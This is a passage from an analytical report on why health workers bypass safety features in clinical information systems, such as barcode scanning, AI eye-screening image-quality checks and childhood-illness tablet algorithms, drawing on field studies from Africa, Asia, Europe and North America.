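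Counting correct forecasts can also make a useful score look useless. Suppose 85 of 100 projects fail at least partially, and an assessor had rated 80 per cent of the failures as having large gaps and 80 per cent of the successes as having small ones. The assessor would have made 80 correct forecasts, fewer than the 85 from predicting that every project would fail.

| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
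| Large gap | 68 | 3 |
| Small gap | 17 | 12 |

The assessor is right about 80 projects, five fewer than someone who predicted failure every time. The assessment would still be worth paying for, because 12 of the 29 projects with small gaps succeeded (41 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of all projects. Nobody can produce such a table for the real model, because that would require a set of projects with scores from before launch and outcomes from afterwards.

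The numbers also depend on what counts as failure. If only total failure counts, the 2003 estimate drops from 85 to 35 per cent, and always predicting survival would be right more often than always predicting failure. Stanforth notes in *Analysing e-Government Project Failure* that judgements of success vary over time and with who is judging. A University of Manchester briefing, *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, called the British health service's £12.4 billion computing programme a partial failure, but allowed that people might consider it a success three, five or ten years later. A forecaster would therefore have to specify in advance who will judge the project and when.

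### Disputes about the scores

Mars's scores are one person's opinion of a service that person helped to build. Using several raters would help, along with measuring how well they agree, as the reviewers of the Seoul drug alerts did. Those reviewers agreed only modestly, even though they were judging single prescriptions with the patient's record in front of them. Raters would probably agree less about a whole hospital's "objectives and values". But rough scores can still predict something. If three assessors differ by six points and the projects they assess differ by forty, the disagreement hardly matters. It is not known whether real projects differ that much.

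People may also disagree because they are describing different things. Barata, Cunha and Melo Santos (2017), in *Mind the gap*, used questionnaires in a 154-bed Portuguese hospital to compare how managers and staff judged its information systems against its quality standards. The two departments they chose, emergency and paediatrics, came under the same hospital policy but differed in their rules, processes, staff motivation and computer support, so the hospital had more than one reality. An assessor can score each department separately and treat a disagreement between managers and staff as a finding, but must say in advance which of the resulting scores is the forecast. That choice is easier for a safety feature than for a whole system, because the most relevant reality is that of the person who will see the warning.

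Giving all seven dimensions equal weight is hard to defend. In KwaZulu-Natal, the gaps in technology and staffing were large, but the service met a need that doctors already felt. Trainees at hospitals up to 300 kilometres away could join the weekly seminars without leaving their patients. Perhaps a small gap in objectives can make up for a lot of missing training. A formula that gave objectives more weight would have forecast success here, but with seven weights to adjust and only a few cases, some combination will fit almost any set of known outcomes. Weights derived from one set of projects would have to predict the outcomes of another.

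The most damaging complaint is that the model can fit any failure. Nyansiro and colleagues identified 181 root causes of failure, grouped them under 18 broader factors such as poor project management and political interference, and sorted them by the model's seven dimensions. This could be evidence that the list of dimensions is complete, but a list too broad to exclude anything would give the same result. Some of the factors, such as "missing or incomplete features", are hardly causes and come close to describing a failed project.

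That breadth becomes a problem when someone treats the ability to match a failure to a gap as evidence that gaps cause failure. Assessors can avoid this by recording the gaps and their sizes before launch, when they can't choose gaps to fit the outcome.

### Kerala's ration cards

Masiero studied a system that people used but that still disappointed them. Poor households in the Indian state of Kerala need a ration card to buy subsidised rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene. In August 2010 an estimated 600,000 applications were stuck in the paper system. The next month the state launched a computer system that let people apply online, usually at a government-run internet centre. Between November 2011 and September 2012, Masiero conducted 126 interviews with officials, designers, cardholders and others. Online applications had almost entirely replaced paper ones, and the internet centres said ration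 cards were among their most requested services.

People still waited a long time for their cards. Every application in the state went to one central office, the Rationing Inspector's, which had too few staff. The designers had concentrated on how people applied and had done very little about that office. Applicants got a receipt with an expected delivery date, but the date often passed without a card. Masiero calls this an expectation failure, a term from earlier research for a system that does not deliver what its stakeholders expected.

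In the seven-dimension model, Masiero classifies the problem under objectives and values, because people wanted faster cards and the design did not provide them. It also fits under staffing and skills, since the inspector's staff had no computer training and barely knew the new software. But a score probably would not have predicted the failure. An assessor who visited the internet centres would have correctly found small gaps. The gap between the design and current practice was also small at the inspector's office, because the design left most of the work there unchanged. The problem was that the design changed too little in the one place that needed change. A score that measures only the distance between design and current practice would tend to miss this kind of failure.

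Masiero makes a different criticism, that the model classifies a gap without explaining why designers left it there. She adds seven classes of cause: informational, technological, financial, organisational, cultural, historical and institutional. She then checks each against the evidence. Ignorance seems unlikely, because the designers worked closely with the department that ran the inspector's office. Cost and technology seem unlikely too, because Kerala could afford the software and less technologically advanced states already had something similar. A political explanation fits better, because the state faced an election in 2011 and voters could see an internet centre but not a faster back office. Kerala's long tradition of civic activism made a service that citizens used directly still more attractive.

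This is a better explanation than "a gap in objectives", partly because the evidence could count against some of the causes. But it is still an explanation after the event, and Masiero acknowledges that the extended model doesn't protect against biased data. The explanation does suggest asking, before launch, who benefits if only the visible part of a system works. The same question applies to a hospital that buys an AI with a prominent warning screen and hires nobody to deal with the warnings.

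### When the system survives and the safeguard doesn't

Even a perfect forecast of project failure would leave most of the question about bypass unanswered. Of the 20 clinics with an oxygen check, ten have staff who bypass it. Suppose two of those ten have abandoned the record system, so their staff never see the check. A perfect forecast of which clinics would abandon the system would identify those two but miss the other eight, which still use it.

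A system can meet common definitions of success even if people bypass its safeguards. Ishijima and colleagues count a system as successful if its intended users at each level understand, adopt and use it. A record system whose users dismissed many oxygen warnings could meet that standard. The Ethiopian land system made records quicker and easier to find, even though some officials bypassed it when they could make money by doing so. Nyansiro and colleagues mention a system the Bangladesh police set up for reporting incidents online. People could file reports, but the police never managed to link the system to the one meant to confirm their identities, so they kept receiving requests under false names and addresses.

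Bypass may even help a system survive. If the oxygen warning had no "acknowledge" button and blocked prescribing until someone entered a genuine reading, the nurse with the broken oximeter would probably go back to paper, and the clinic might soon give up on the software. The button lets the nurse keep using the software but skip the check. In clinics like that one, a large gap could leave the software in use with an ineffective safety feature, and a study that recorded only whether the system survived would count the gap score's forecast of failure as wrong.

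Safety features make the model easier to test than whole systems do. A hospital may introduce a major system once in ten years, and people then argue about whether it failed. But a record system with five safety features in 20 clinics provides 100 combinations of feature and clinic. Researchers can score the gap for each combination in advance and measure its bypass rate within months. The combinations amount to fewer than 100 independent cases, because features in the same clinic share staff and shortages, but they would still provide far more evidence than one more post-mortem.

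## From mismatch to workaround in health information systems

At a North American health centre, the law required intensive care nurses to assess every patient fully and write up the results within the first 90 minutes of each shift. A new computer system recorded the time of each entry in a document that could serve as legal evidence. But when a shift began with a critically ill patient who needed care at once, the nurses could not write up their assessments until much later. They had easily got round the rule when they kept records by hand. The computer system made that much harder, and one way they coped was by not using it.

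Heeks and colleagues took this case from a 1998 study by Paré and Elam. The system contained no AI, but the case clearly shows the steps from gap to bypass. The design requires staff to do something that local conditions make difficult or impossible, so they find another way to get their work done. The protection is either lost or moves elsewhere, for instance from the software to a nurse's own judgement.

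The 90-minute rule was presumably meant to keep patients from going unassessed for long, and the time stamp made the record hard to falsify. A nurse at a critically ill patient's bedside was probably watching that patient closely, so a late write-up may have done that patient little harm, but any other patients in the nurse's care may have waited longer. The time stamp did not make the rule easier to follow, and nurses who avoided the system lost whatever protection it offered.

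Heeks and colleagues classify the gap under processes and objectives. They add that nurses also avoided the system because its standardised reports gave experienced nurses no way to show their extra expertise. They don't estimate how many nurses avoided it for either reason.

A gap does not always lead to a workaround. The British nurses had rarely written the care plans that their new system depended on, but they started writing them, and their work took longer. An assessor who finds a large gap therefore still has to judge whether staff will do the extra work or avoid it.

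### Somewhere else to go

Staff can stop using a system only if they have another way to do the job. In Southern African public hospitals, many used WhatsApp. For *WhatsApp as an improvisation of health information systems*, Kapepo, Van Belle and Weimann (2024) interviewed 31 people, mostly doctors, about how staff referred patients to specialists at two hospitals in South Africa's Western Cape and two in Namibia's Khomas region. The official alternative was Vula, a phone app for sending referrals.

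Vula did not fit the work well. The IT staff who introduced it had consulted senior managers but not the doctors who would use it. Some questions accepted only one answer, so doctors who needed to give several typed the extra diagnoses into boxes meant for something else. There was training at the start but little afterwards. The hospitals provided little or no internet access, so staff used their own phones and paid for their own data. Some doctors added paper referral letters, and others turned to WhatsApp.

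A doctor in Namibia described how whoever saw a patient first could take a history, make an assessment and post it to a WhatsApp group that included a specialist in internal medicine. This was faster than the official referral pathway, and it let staff deal with some less serious cases without sending the patient to a bigger hospital.

The protections they lost mainly concerned privacy and records. Staff photographed patients without asking for consent. Patient data sat on personal phones and another company's servers, outside the control of the hospitals' IT departments, and this broke South Africa's data protection law. Information in a chat group was also separate from the official record, so the next clinician might not find it. They kept the protection of specialist review, which now took place in the chat group, perhaps sooner than before.

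Kapepo and colleagues connect these workarounds to the design-reality gap by sorting interview passages under its dimensions. Management problems were prominent, with 47 passages in Namibia and 30 in South Africa. These counts measure how often people talked about a problem, not how often it caused a workaround. The study did not measure harm to patients. Neither health department had made Vula compulsory at the time, and many staff thought it was optional, although the article describes the systems as mandated. The Western Cape later made Vula its official referral tool.

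Staff might also have used WhatsApp even if Vula had suited them. WhatsApp was already on their phones and their colleagues answered quickly, which one doctor praised. A gap score doesn't measure the attraction of a rival tool, so two hospitals with equally awkward software could have very different rates of bypass if only one has a convenient alternative.

### Doing the work twice

The electronic vaccination register in Siaya County, Kenya, created extra work for nurses, who had to enter each child's details both on a tablet and on paper because the health ministry still required paper records. But the tablet also showed them which vaccines a child was due. Researchers visited 12 clinics and hospitals, interviewed 19 health workers and watched 58 visits by children for *Integration of a Digital Health Intervention Into Immunization Clinic Workflows in Kenya*.

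In 42 of those visits (72 per cent), staff used the tablet and the paper forms side by side, as the designers intended. In five, they used paper during the visit and entered the data on the tablet later. In the remaining 11 they used only paper. The researchers blamed the failure to use the tablet during visits on performance problems, including freezing and lost connections. Health workers also said they sometimes put off tablet entry when a session was busy.

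As with the late notes at Penda's clinics, the reminder then comes too late, after the child has gone home. An audit of completed records would not show this delay. Some protection remained in Kenya because nurses still had their paper forms and knew the schedule. Some nurses worked out the next appointment from a wall calendar, although the tablet calculated the date automatically. They had some reason to, since software faults made the register show parts of the schedule incorrectly and wrongly list some children as having missed vaccines.

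All 19 health workers said they were satisfied with the register and found it easy to use. But eight said they had too few staff to use it properly, and six disagreed that using the tablet and paper together worked well. An assessor who asked only whether people liked the software would have found almost no design-reality gap.

A software upgrade shortly before the study had also slowed the register down and sometimes made it close unexpectedly. An assessment at the 2018 launch could not have included these problems. The observers' presence may have made staff more diligent than usual, so 72 per cent is probably an overestimate. The researchers identify the mismatch they found with Heeks's design-reality gap, but they added this concept to their theory after seeing the data, so their study supports the idea but did not test it.

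### Counting skipped scans

The numbers are much larger for barcode checks, which compare the patient's wristband and the medicine packet with the prescription. Koppel and colleagues traced 15 kinds of workaround to 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Some barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. Staff who had seen batteries fail kept them charging constantly, which made them fail sooner. Some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms or had to stay plugged in outside in the corridor, so nurses took the scanner in without the cart and could not see the on-screen warning that they had the wrong patient.

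Other causes started in the pharmacy. If it sent two 20 mg tablets when the computer listed one 40 mg tablet, the nurse had the right dose but could not get a matching scan. The nurse could not fix this mismatch during a medicine round.

Koppel and colleagues also analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals, covering 307,698 doses. Nurses recorded 10.3 per cent of doses without a confirming scan of the medicine, and overrode the wristband check 4.2 per cent of the time. In 24,620 of the 31,772 medicine overrides, the recorded reason amounted to "it won't scan", which doesn't show whether the barcode or the scanner was at fault. The logs also don't capture workarounds that produce a successful scan, such as using a spare copy of a patient's wristband, so the true rate of bypass was probably higher than the override rate, although some overrides were harmless.

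*Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025), a study of a London hospital trust, shows local conditions more clearly because all its wards used the same software. It covers 613,868 doses on five wards between April 2019 and July 2020.

| Ward | Medicines scanned overall | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Acute medical (busiest) | 5.6% | Fell from about 25% to about 5% |
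| Neurology and neurosurgery, ward N1 | 44.2% | Rose from under 20% to over 55% |
| Neurology and neurosurgery, ward N5 | 7% | Fell from about 25% to about 10% |
| Urology, ward W2 | 67% | Started above 50%, then halved |
| Urology, ward W4 | 45% | Started above 50%, then halved |

The busiest ward, which took emergencies, almost gave up scanning, while the two urology wards, which mainly took planned admissions, did better. The gap model roughly predicts this, since the design assumed that nurses had time to follow the steps in order. But the two neurology wards gave similar numbers of doses a day, and one had a scanning rate six times the other's. On the ward with the higher rate, a senior nurse had started a campaign that included regular feedback on scanning rates and recognition for the people who scanned most. A gap score from before the system's launch would probably have rated these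 two wards about the same.

Scanning also declined on four of the five wards, so a forecast could look correct after one month but wrong after a year, or the reverse. The pandemic began during the study and may explain part of the decline, because taking scanners into isolation rooms was difficult.

The London study also casts doubt on the reasons nurses record for not scanning a medicine. On four wards, the most common was "barcode unreadable", the first option on the menu. Observers elsewhere in the trust saw nurses skip the prompt without trying to scan. Some barcodes were unreadable, but a manager who trusted the log might spend money on better labels when the problem was a shortage of time or scanners. The American logs could easily have the same fault.

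### Do workarounds cause errors?

In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues sent observers to follow nurses in Dutch hospitals, because computer logs can't show whether a patient got the wrong medicine. The observers watched nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

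If 10 per cent of doses without a workaround involved an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply errors in about 25 per cent of doses with one. That is a large difference, but the error rate would be about 2.5 times as high, not three times.

Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, analysed the same observations and found at least one workaround in each of 3,633 doses, or 62.7 per cent. (The 2018 paper's summary gives 66 per cent.) In 36 per cent of those cases the nurse did not follow the procedure at all, for example by not scanning anything. Another 28 per cent involved problems with scanning the patient, such as a missing wristband. The Dutch rate is far above the American 10.3 per cent, but the Dutch observers recorded any departure from the procedure, whereas the American logs recorded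 only overrides.

The association does not prove that workarounds cause errors. A rushed nurse may skip a scan and also forget a tablet, in which case the rush caused both. If the pharmacy sends the wrong medicine, that error may force the nurse to work around the scanner. Missed doses made up 78 per cent of the errors, and wrong doses 6 per cent. A missed dose may never be scanned, so an observer could record a single event as both a workaround and an error. Statistical adjustment can account only for factors that the observers recorded.

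Workload is the most plausible common cause. When nurses had six or more patients each, 85 per cent of doses involved a workaround, compared with 45 per cent when they had five or fewer. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high with the heavier load, though the confidence interval was wide (2.90 to 10.83). Workarounds were also more common on evening rounds than on morning ones. Nurses' experience made no clear difference.

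The share of medicines with barcodes made no clear difference either, but this is only weak evidence against the gap model. The comparison was between hospitals above and below 99 per cent, and the interval ran from 0.47 to 3.15, so we can infer little from it about a hospital where half the packets have no barcode. For prediction, van der Veen and colleagues make a strong case for recording the number of patients per nurse, which an assessor can find out before a system arrives.

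### Which gaps recur

Allowing for some overlap, the causes in these four settings fit the seven dimensions as follows.

| Dimension | Causes of workarounds | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Unreadable barcodes, questions that accept only one answer, children wrongly listed as overdue | Barcodes, referrals, vaccination |
| Technology | Dead batteries, weak connections, slow software | Barcodes, referrals, vaccination |
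| Processes | Assessment due during an emergency, slow referral pathway, double entry, tablets in a different strength | All four |
| Objectives and values | Reports that hide expertise, reluctance to wake a patient | Intensive care, barcodes |
| Staffing and skills | Too many patients per nurse, too few trained users | Barcodes, referrals, vaccination |
| Management systems and structures | Doctors not consulted, policies missing or unknown to staff | Barcodes, referrals |
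| Other resources | Staff paying for data, too few scanners or tablets | Barcodes, referrals, vaccination |

Gaps in processes appear in every case, but they are less informative than the others because every workaround departs from a procedure, so anyone who starts with workarounds will find one. Gaps in technology, information, staffing and other resources each appear in three of the four settings. They are more useful because an assessor can check them separately from the workaround, for example by testing whether batteries last a shift.

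Staff lack time in all four settings, but the model splits this problem across several headings. It looks like a process problem in intensive care, a staffing problem in the Dutch hospitals, and partly a result of slow software in Kenya. An assessor who gave each of these a moderate score could easily miss that they all draw on the same few minutes. It would be simpler, and probably more accurate, to add up the minutes a safety feature takes and compare the total with the minutes staff have.

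Conflicts over objectives appear least often. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds, and in their month of logs only four overrides gave a reason such as "no need to scan". Nurses may generally agree with the purpose of the check, or they may be reluctant to record that they consider it pointless.

Other reviews find similar patterns. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, found that problems with materials, system design and the work environment appeared only as barriers. Thomas, Jenkins and George (2024), in *A systematic review and qualitative evidence synthesis of factors affecting mHealth adoption*, reviewed 22 studies of mobile health tools in India. They report weak networks, missing electricity and phone costs that employers did not reimburse, and they recommend closing design-reality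 gaps. However, they studied whether people use the tools, not whether they bypass the safeguards.

If design-reality gaps cause workarounds, a system that fits its setting should lead to fewer workarounds. *Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care* concludes that staff readily accepted a barcode system tailored to care homes, with little evidence of unsafe workarounds. This is consistent with the model, but care home work differs from acute hospital work in many ways besides the software.

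### When a workaround protects the patient

A common objection is that workarounds often help patients. Koppel and colleagues accept that they can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. A nurse may give an urgent drug without scanning it, or avoid waking a patient to find a wristband. In London, some nurses gave a medicine in a different form from the one prescribed so the patient would not miss a dose. Indian community health workers who had trouble typing used speech-to-text and emojis, which seems harmless.

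Lichtner and Dowding (2022) argue in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that a barcode check prevents errors only if, before the patient takes the medicine, the nurse confirms that the wristband belongs to the patient, scans it to open the right record, scans the medicine against that record, and finishes with one patient before starting on another. A workaround that keeps these steps still protects against errors. For example, if a wristband has come off, the nurse can ask for the patient's name and date of birth and check them against the band before scanning it, whereas scanning a copy on the doorjamb skips that check.

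Their paper is conceptual and contains no data, but it identifies a factor that a gap score leaves out, which is what staff do in place of the intended step. The score might correctly predict that staff will stop scanning wristbands on patients' wrists, but whether that becomes a bypass depends on the substitute. An assessor would have to ask staff what they would likely do instead and then check which errors that would still catch.

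Lichtner and Dowding also point out that following the procedure perfectly can lead to harm. If a doctor enters a prescription in the wrong patient's record, every scan will match, and the wrong patient will get the drug unless the nurse knows the patient and questions the order. This is a weak reason to skip the scan, because a nurse can scan the medicine and still question the order.

None of these studies counted how many workarounds protected patients. The Dutch results suggest that most did not, since errors were more common when nurses used workarounds. But a minority may still have helped, and the observers never had to intervene, though they were ready to do so if they saw a potentially dangerous error.

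Staff who say their workarounds are safe may be sincere and still be wrong, because the benefit is immediate and the harm is rare. Over one year at four of the American hospitals, barcode alerts apparently led nurses to change what they were doing in nearly four of every 1,000 checks, so a nurse who skipped the scan would save time on every dose and usually see nothing go wrong. But an alert can matter a great deal when it appears. In one month on four of the London wards, nurses received 114 warnings that they had scanned the wrong patient's wristband, and they changed what they were doing after 93 of them.

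## Image-quality checks and fixed algorithms in under-resourced clinics

A nurse can skip a barcode scan and still give the patient the medicine, but other safety features withhold something staff need until they meet a condition. For example, an AI that checks for eye disease may grade only clear photographs, and a tablet computer may hide its treatment advice until a health worker answers a list of questions about a sick child. Staff in poorly funded clinics often struggle to meet such conditions. They seem much more likely to bypass the safety feature when they can easily fake the input.

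### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Thailand set a goal of checking 60 per cent of people with diabetes every year for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. It had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take ten weeks. Google's AI could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

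For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics trying the system. This was an early trial, and later programmes have handled rejected photographs differently.

Google had trained the AI on high-quality scans and set it to reject any picture below a quality threshold. A blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease, so grading such a picture could give a sick patient a false all-clear. The Thai clinics produced many pictures like this because nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some clinics left the ceiling lights on, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng noted in *From Proof of Concept to Production*. Bright light shrinks the pupil, so the camera sees less of the retina.

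The AI rejected more than a fifth of the images. A 2026 overview in the journal Retinal Physician cites a later report on the Thai system in which the rejection rate ranged from 8 to 39 per cent, presumably from the best site to the worst.

| What happened in the clinics | Effect on the quality check | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day | Worked as designed | Extra referral |
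| Nurses took the photograph again | Applied to the new photograph | Delay |
| Nurses edited a rejected photograph | Defeated if the edited picture passed with details still missing | Attempted bypass |
| A nurse wanted a diagnosis from two partial photographs | Defeated if the AI graded an unreliable composite | Possible bypass |
| Photographs uploaded slowly | None | Delay |
| Some patients avoided the AI in case it sent them straight to hospital | None, because there was no AI result to protect | Refusal of the AI |

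Only editing or combining the pictures could have bypassed the check, and none of these accounts reports that either led the system to grade an unreadable picture. The MIT Technology Review article describes the retakes and edits as a waste of the nurses' time.

The patients who stayed away belong in a different category from the Penda clinicians who wrote up their notes too late for AI Consult's feedback. AI Consult's alerts are meant to catch clinicians' mistakes, so avoiding the tool removes that protection. The Thai quality check was meant to catch the AI's mistakes, so patients who avoided the AI lost the chance of a quick result but were not exposed to those mistakes.

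Nurses often disagreed with the check. They were frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed no disease and the patient would be making an unnecessary trip. But they could not override the check to get a result, so the burden fell mainly on patients, some of whom had no car or could not easily take time off work.

Besides having eye specialists review rejected pictures before any referral, Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. That would save some patients a journey, but it would also let nurses override the image-quality check, and it is difficult to tell good overrides from bad ones.

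### What a visit could have foretold

The Thai clinics differed from the design on at least five of the model's seven dimensions. The photographs were worse than the ones Google had trained the AI on (information). Rooms were too bright and internet connections slow (technology). Nurses had little time for each patient (processes), and some patients could not spare the time or money for a second visit (other resources). Taking a good picture of the retina also requires skill (staffing), which clinics in rich countries can lack too. In a Temple University study in Philadelphia, covered by the medical news site MDedge, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, which had a trained photographer.

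*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that nurses and patients could have helped prevent these oversights if researchers had studied the clinics before deployment. Some of this is hindsight, but a ceiling light is easy to notice. Taking 50 photographs in each clinic, running them through the quality check and counting the rejections would have been inexpensive and more useful than a gap score. Beede and colleagues likewise recommend studying how a system works in real care before it is widely used, and their study did this for later sites.

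Published accuracy figures would have been a poor substitute for a visit. In a 2019 study, Google's system had already detected 96.9 per cent of moderate or worse disease in stored Thai photographs, but stored photographs can't show how many pictures a hurried nurse will have to retake. Many accuracy studies also exclude ungradable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 review, cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies had left them out of their results.

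An assessor could therefore have foreseen the rejections, and perhaps roughly how many each clinic would have. A high gap score would have suggested trouble in general, but not how nurses would respond. Someone who read it as a forecast of bypass would have expected nurses to find a way past the check, but repeat photographs and extra referrals were more common. To predict those, the assessor would have had to ask, as with barcode scans, what else nurses could do when the check rejected a photograph.

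### Strict checks and lenient ones

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of Google's system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The AI detected 91.4 per cent of vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8 per cent for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. The two were almost equally good at identifying patients without vision-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5 per cent of patients, for disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

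Nurses at the sites couldn't skip the specialists' check because they had no part in it, but a programme that needs a specialist to look at every picture saves little specialist time. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) wrote that slow internet and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

The same AI has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Staff there try up to three photographs of each eye. If all three fail, they use drops to widen the pupil, and if the AI still cannot grade the eye, they refer the patient. Staff therefore have a legitimate next step after a rejection, which gives them less reason to bypass the image-quality check.

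Rejections are still common. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The AI classified 947 (20.9 per cent) as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 596 (13.1 per cent) for specialists. The AI therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that specialists could read. Its developers had set a strict threshold to make the diagnoses more accurate, and Brant and colleagues say each institution could in principle adjust it.

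Many of the other rejected pictures were probably unreadable to anyone, so a looser threshold would only have let unreadable pictures through. The AI rejected 32.5 per cent of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9 per cent from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest cloudy eyes and pupils that don't open fully as possible reasons. An assessor could forecast rejections at a new site from patients' ages alone.

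*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a different AI in the Indian state of Punjab. The researchers set up a darkroom with sealed windows at a community health centre. Patients sat in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen, and an optometrist with 15 days of extra training took the pictures. The researchers had planned for 30.3 per cent of images to be ungradable, but human graders rejected only 50 of 686 eyes (7.3 per cent). A forecast based on earlier clinics would have been about four times too high, probably in part because of the darkroom and the training.

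The AI's own quality check rejected only four of those 50 eyes and accepted the rest, including many with cataracts. Staff had no reason to bypass a check that rarely stopped them, and an assessor would have rated it a very good fit for the clinic, but it gave patients very little protection. A low bypass rate can therefore mean that a safety feature suits the clinic or that it does almost nothing, and neither a gap score nor a count of bypasses would distinguish the two.

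### Referrals that patients don't follow

A quality check that sends patients to a specialist protects their sight only if they go. In Punjab, the programme referred 64 people because of signs of disease, and only nine are known to have gone. Researchers reached 28 of the 64, so a few more may have gone. The most common reason people gave for not going was the harvest.

Attendance was better in a randomised trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that, among people whose disease needed a referral, 35.9 per cent of those screened with AI attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had standard screening. Timing may explain much of the difference. Under the trial's plan, *Artificial intelligence-supported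 diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the AI group would get their results and counselling on the spot, while the others would wait for a phone call, typically for two to four weeks.

Even so, nearly two-thirds of the AI group with referable disease did not see a specialist within eight weeks. Suppose an AI rejects the photographs of 20 out of 100 patients and refers all 20. At the Tanzanian rate, about seven would see a specialist and 13 would have no diagnosis. The number without a diagnosis could easily be higher, since "the picture was unclear" is a weaker reason to travel than "you have an eye disease". The quality check would protect those 13 people only from a false result, even though no clinician had bypassed a safety feature.

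AI eye screening has spread a good deal since the Thai study. Google has licensed its model to partners in India and Thailand. According to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook, Thailand's health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer in November 2026 that includes developing AI eye screening, with a target of raising the number of people screened from two million to four million. Retinal Physician reports that three systems have US clearance, but that few national screening programmes have adopted such tools widely. It also warns that screening without a working referral route may find disease that nobody can treat in time.

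### Tablets for sick children

The tablet programs that guide health workers in caring for sick children mostly run on fixed rules. They build on the World Health Organization's Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) guidance, under which health workers check young children for a standard set of signs before choosing a treatment. If a child has a cough, they count the child's breaths.

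Health workers often skip steps when they have only paper guidance. In a 2013 evaluation in Burkina Faso, health workers checked only 28 per cent of children for three danger signs and classified only 15 per cent correctly (cited in Blanchet, Lewis and colleagues, 2016, *A mixed methods protocol to evaluate the effect and cost-effectiveness*).

The Swiss charity Terre des hommes put the guidance on a tablet there, in a project called IeDA. *Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)* reports that the clinician must answer a series of questions about the child and do a rapid malaria test before the tablet lists the possible illnesses and their treatments. In *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*, Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested whether the tablet made staff follow the guidance more closely. They used a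 stepped-wedge trial, in which districts start using a tool at different times, in random order, and those still waiting serve as a comparison.

*Predicting malaria epidemics in Burkina Faso with machine learning* reports that staff at participating clinics used the tablet in 92 per cent of children's consultations, and credits the project with cutting antibiotic use by about 6 to 15 per cent. Few health workers therefore avoided the tablet altogether, but the usage figure doesn't show whether staff examined the child before answering the tablet's questions.

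Researchers sent observers into consulting rooms to see what staff did with ePOCT+ in Tanzania and ALMANACH in Somalia. ePOCT+ also uses simple blood tests and a pulse oximeter.

| | ePOCT+ in Tanzania | ALMANACH in Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Clinics randomly given the tool or usual care | The same seven facilities before and after |
| Consultations observed | 225 in each group | More than 600 in each period |
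| Checks made without the tool | 26% of 14 main symptoms and signs | 1.3% for danger signs |
| Checks made with the tool | 46% | 99% |
| Antibiotic prescribing | 37.3% with the tool, 76.4% without | 16.0% after, 58.1% before |

The Tanzanian figures come from *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a 2026 review, and the Somali ones from *Impact of digital clinical decision support on quality of care*. After adjustment, the Tanzanian tool raised the share of signs checked by 15 percentage points. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, a larger Tanzanian trial with 44,306 children, found that ePOCT+ made an antibiotic prescription almost three times less likely.

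Similar tools in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda reduced antibiotic use by less or not at all. The researchers who ran the larger Tanzanian trial think ePOCT+ did better mainly because it covers more illnesses and adds tests such as C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. If they are right, the quality of the advice may matter as much as how well the tablet fits the clinic.

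### Skipped steps and invented answers

*A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (Tan et al., 2024) reports that even with the digital algorithm ePOCT+, Tanzanian health workers checked fewer than half of the 14 symptoms and signs, and checked many of them no more often than staff in the comparison clinics did. Since the program prompts for symptoms, signs and test results, some staff may have typed answers about things they had not examined. It is easier to enter a breathing rate without looking at the child than to fake a photograph of a retina.

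The observers' figures don't prove that this happened, because some staff may not have used the tablet for every child, and the program may not have asked about all 14 signs each time. To find out, researchers would need to compare an observer's notes with the tablet's record of the same consultation.

Invented answers could lead to too much treatment or too little. A health worker who wanted to give an antibiotic could report fast breathing, while one in a hurry could answer "no" to everything and make a sick child look well. The large fall in prescribing suggests that inventing symptoms to justify antibiotics was not common, but it is not evidence against false "no" answers, which would also reduce prescribing. The larger Tanzanian trial offers some reassurance, because treatment failed no more often in clinics with the tool. However, an average across thousands of mostly mild illnesses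 could hide a few seriously ill children whom staff missed.

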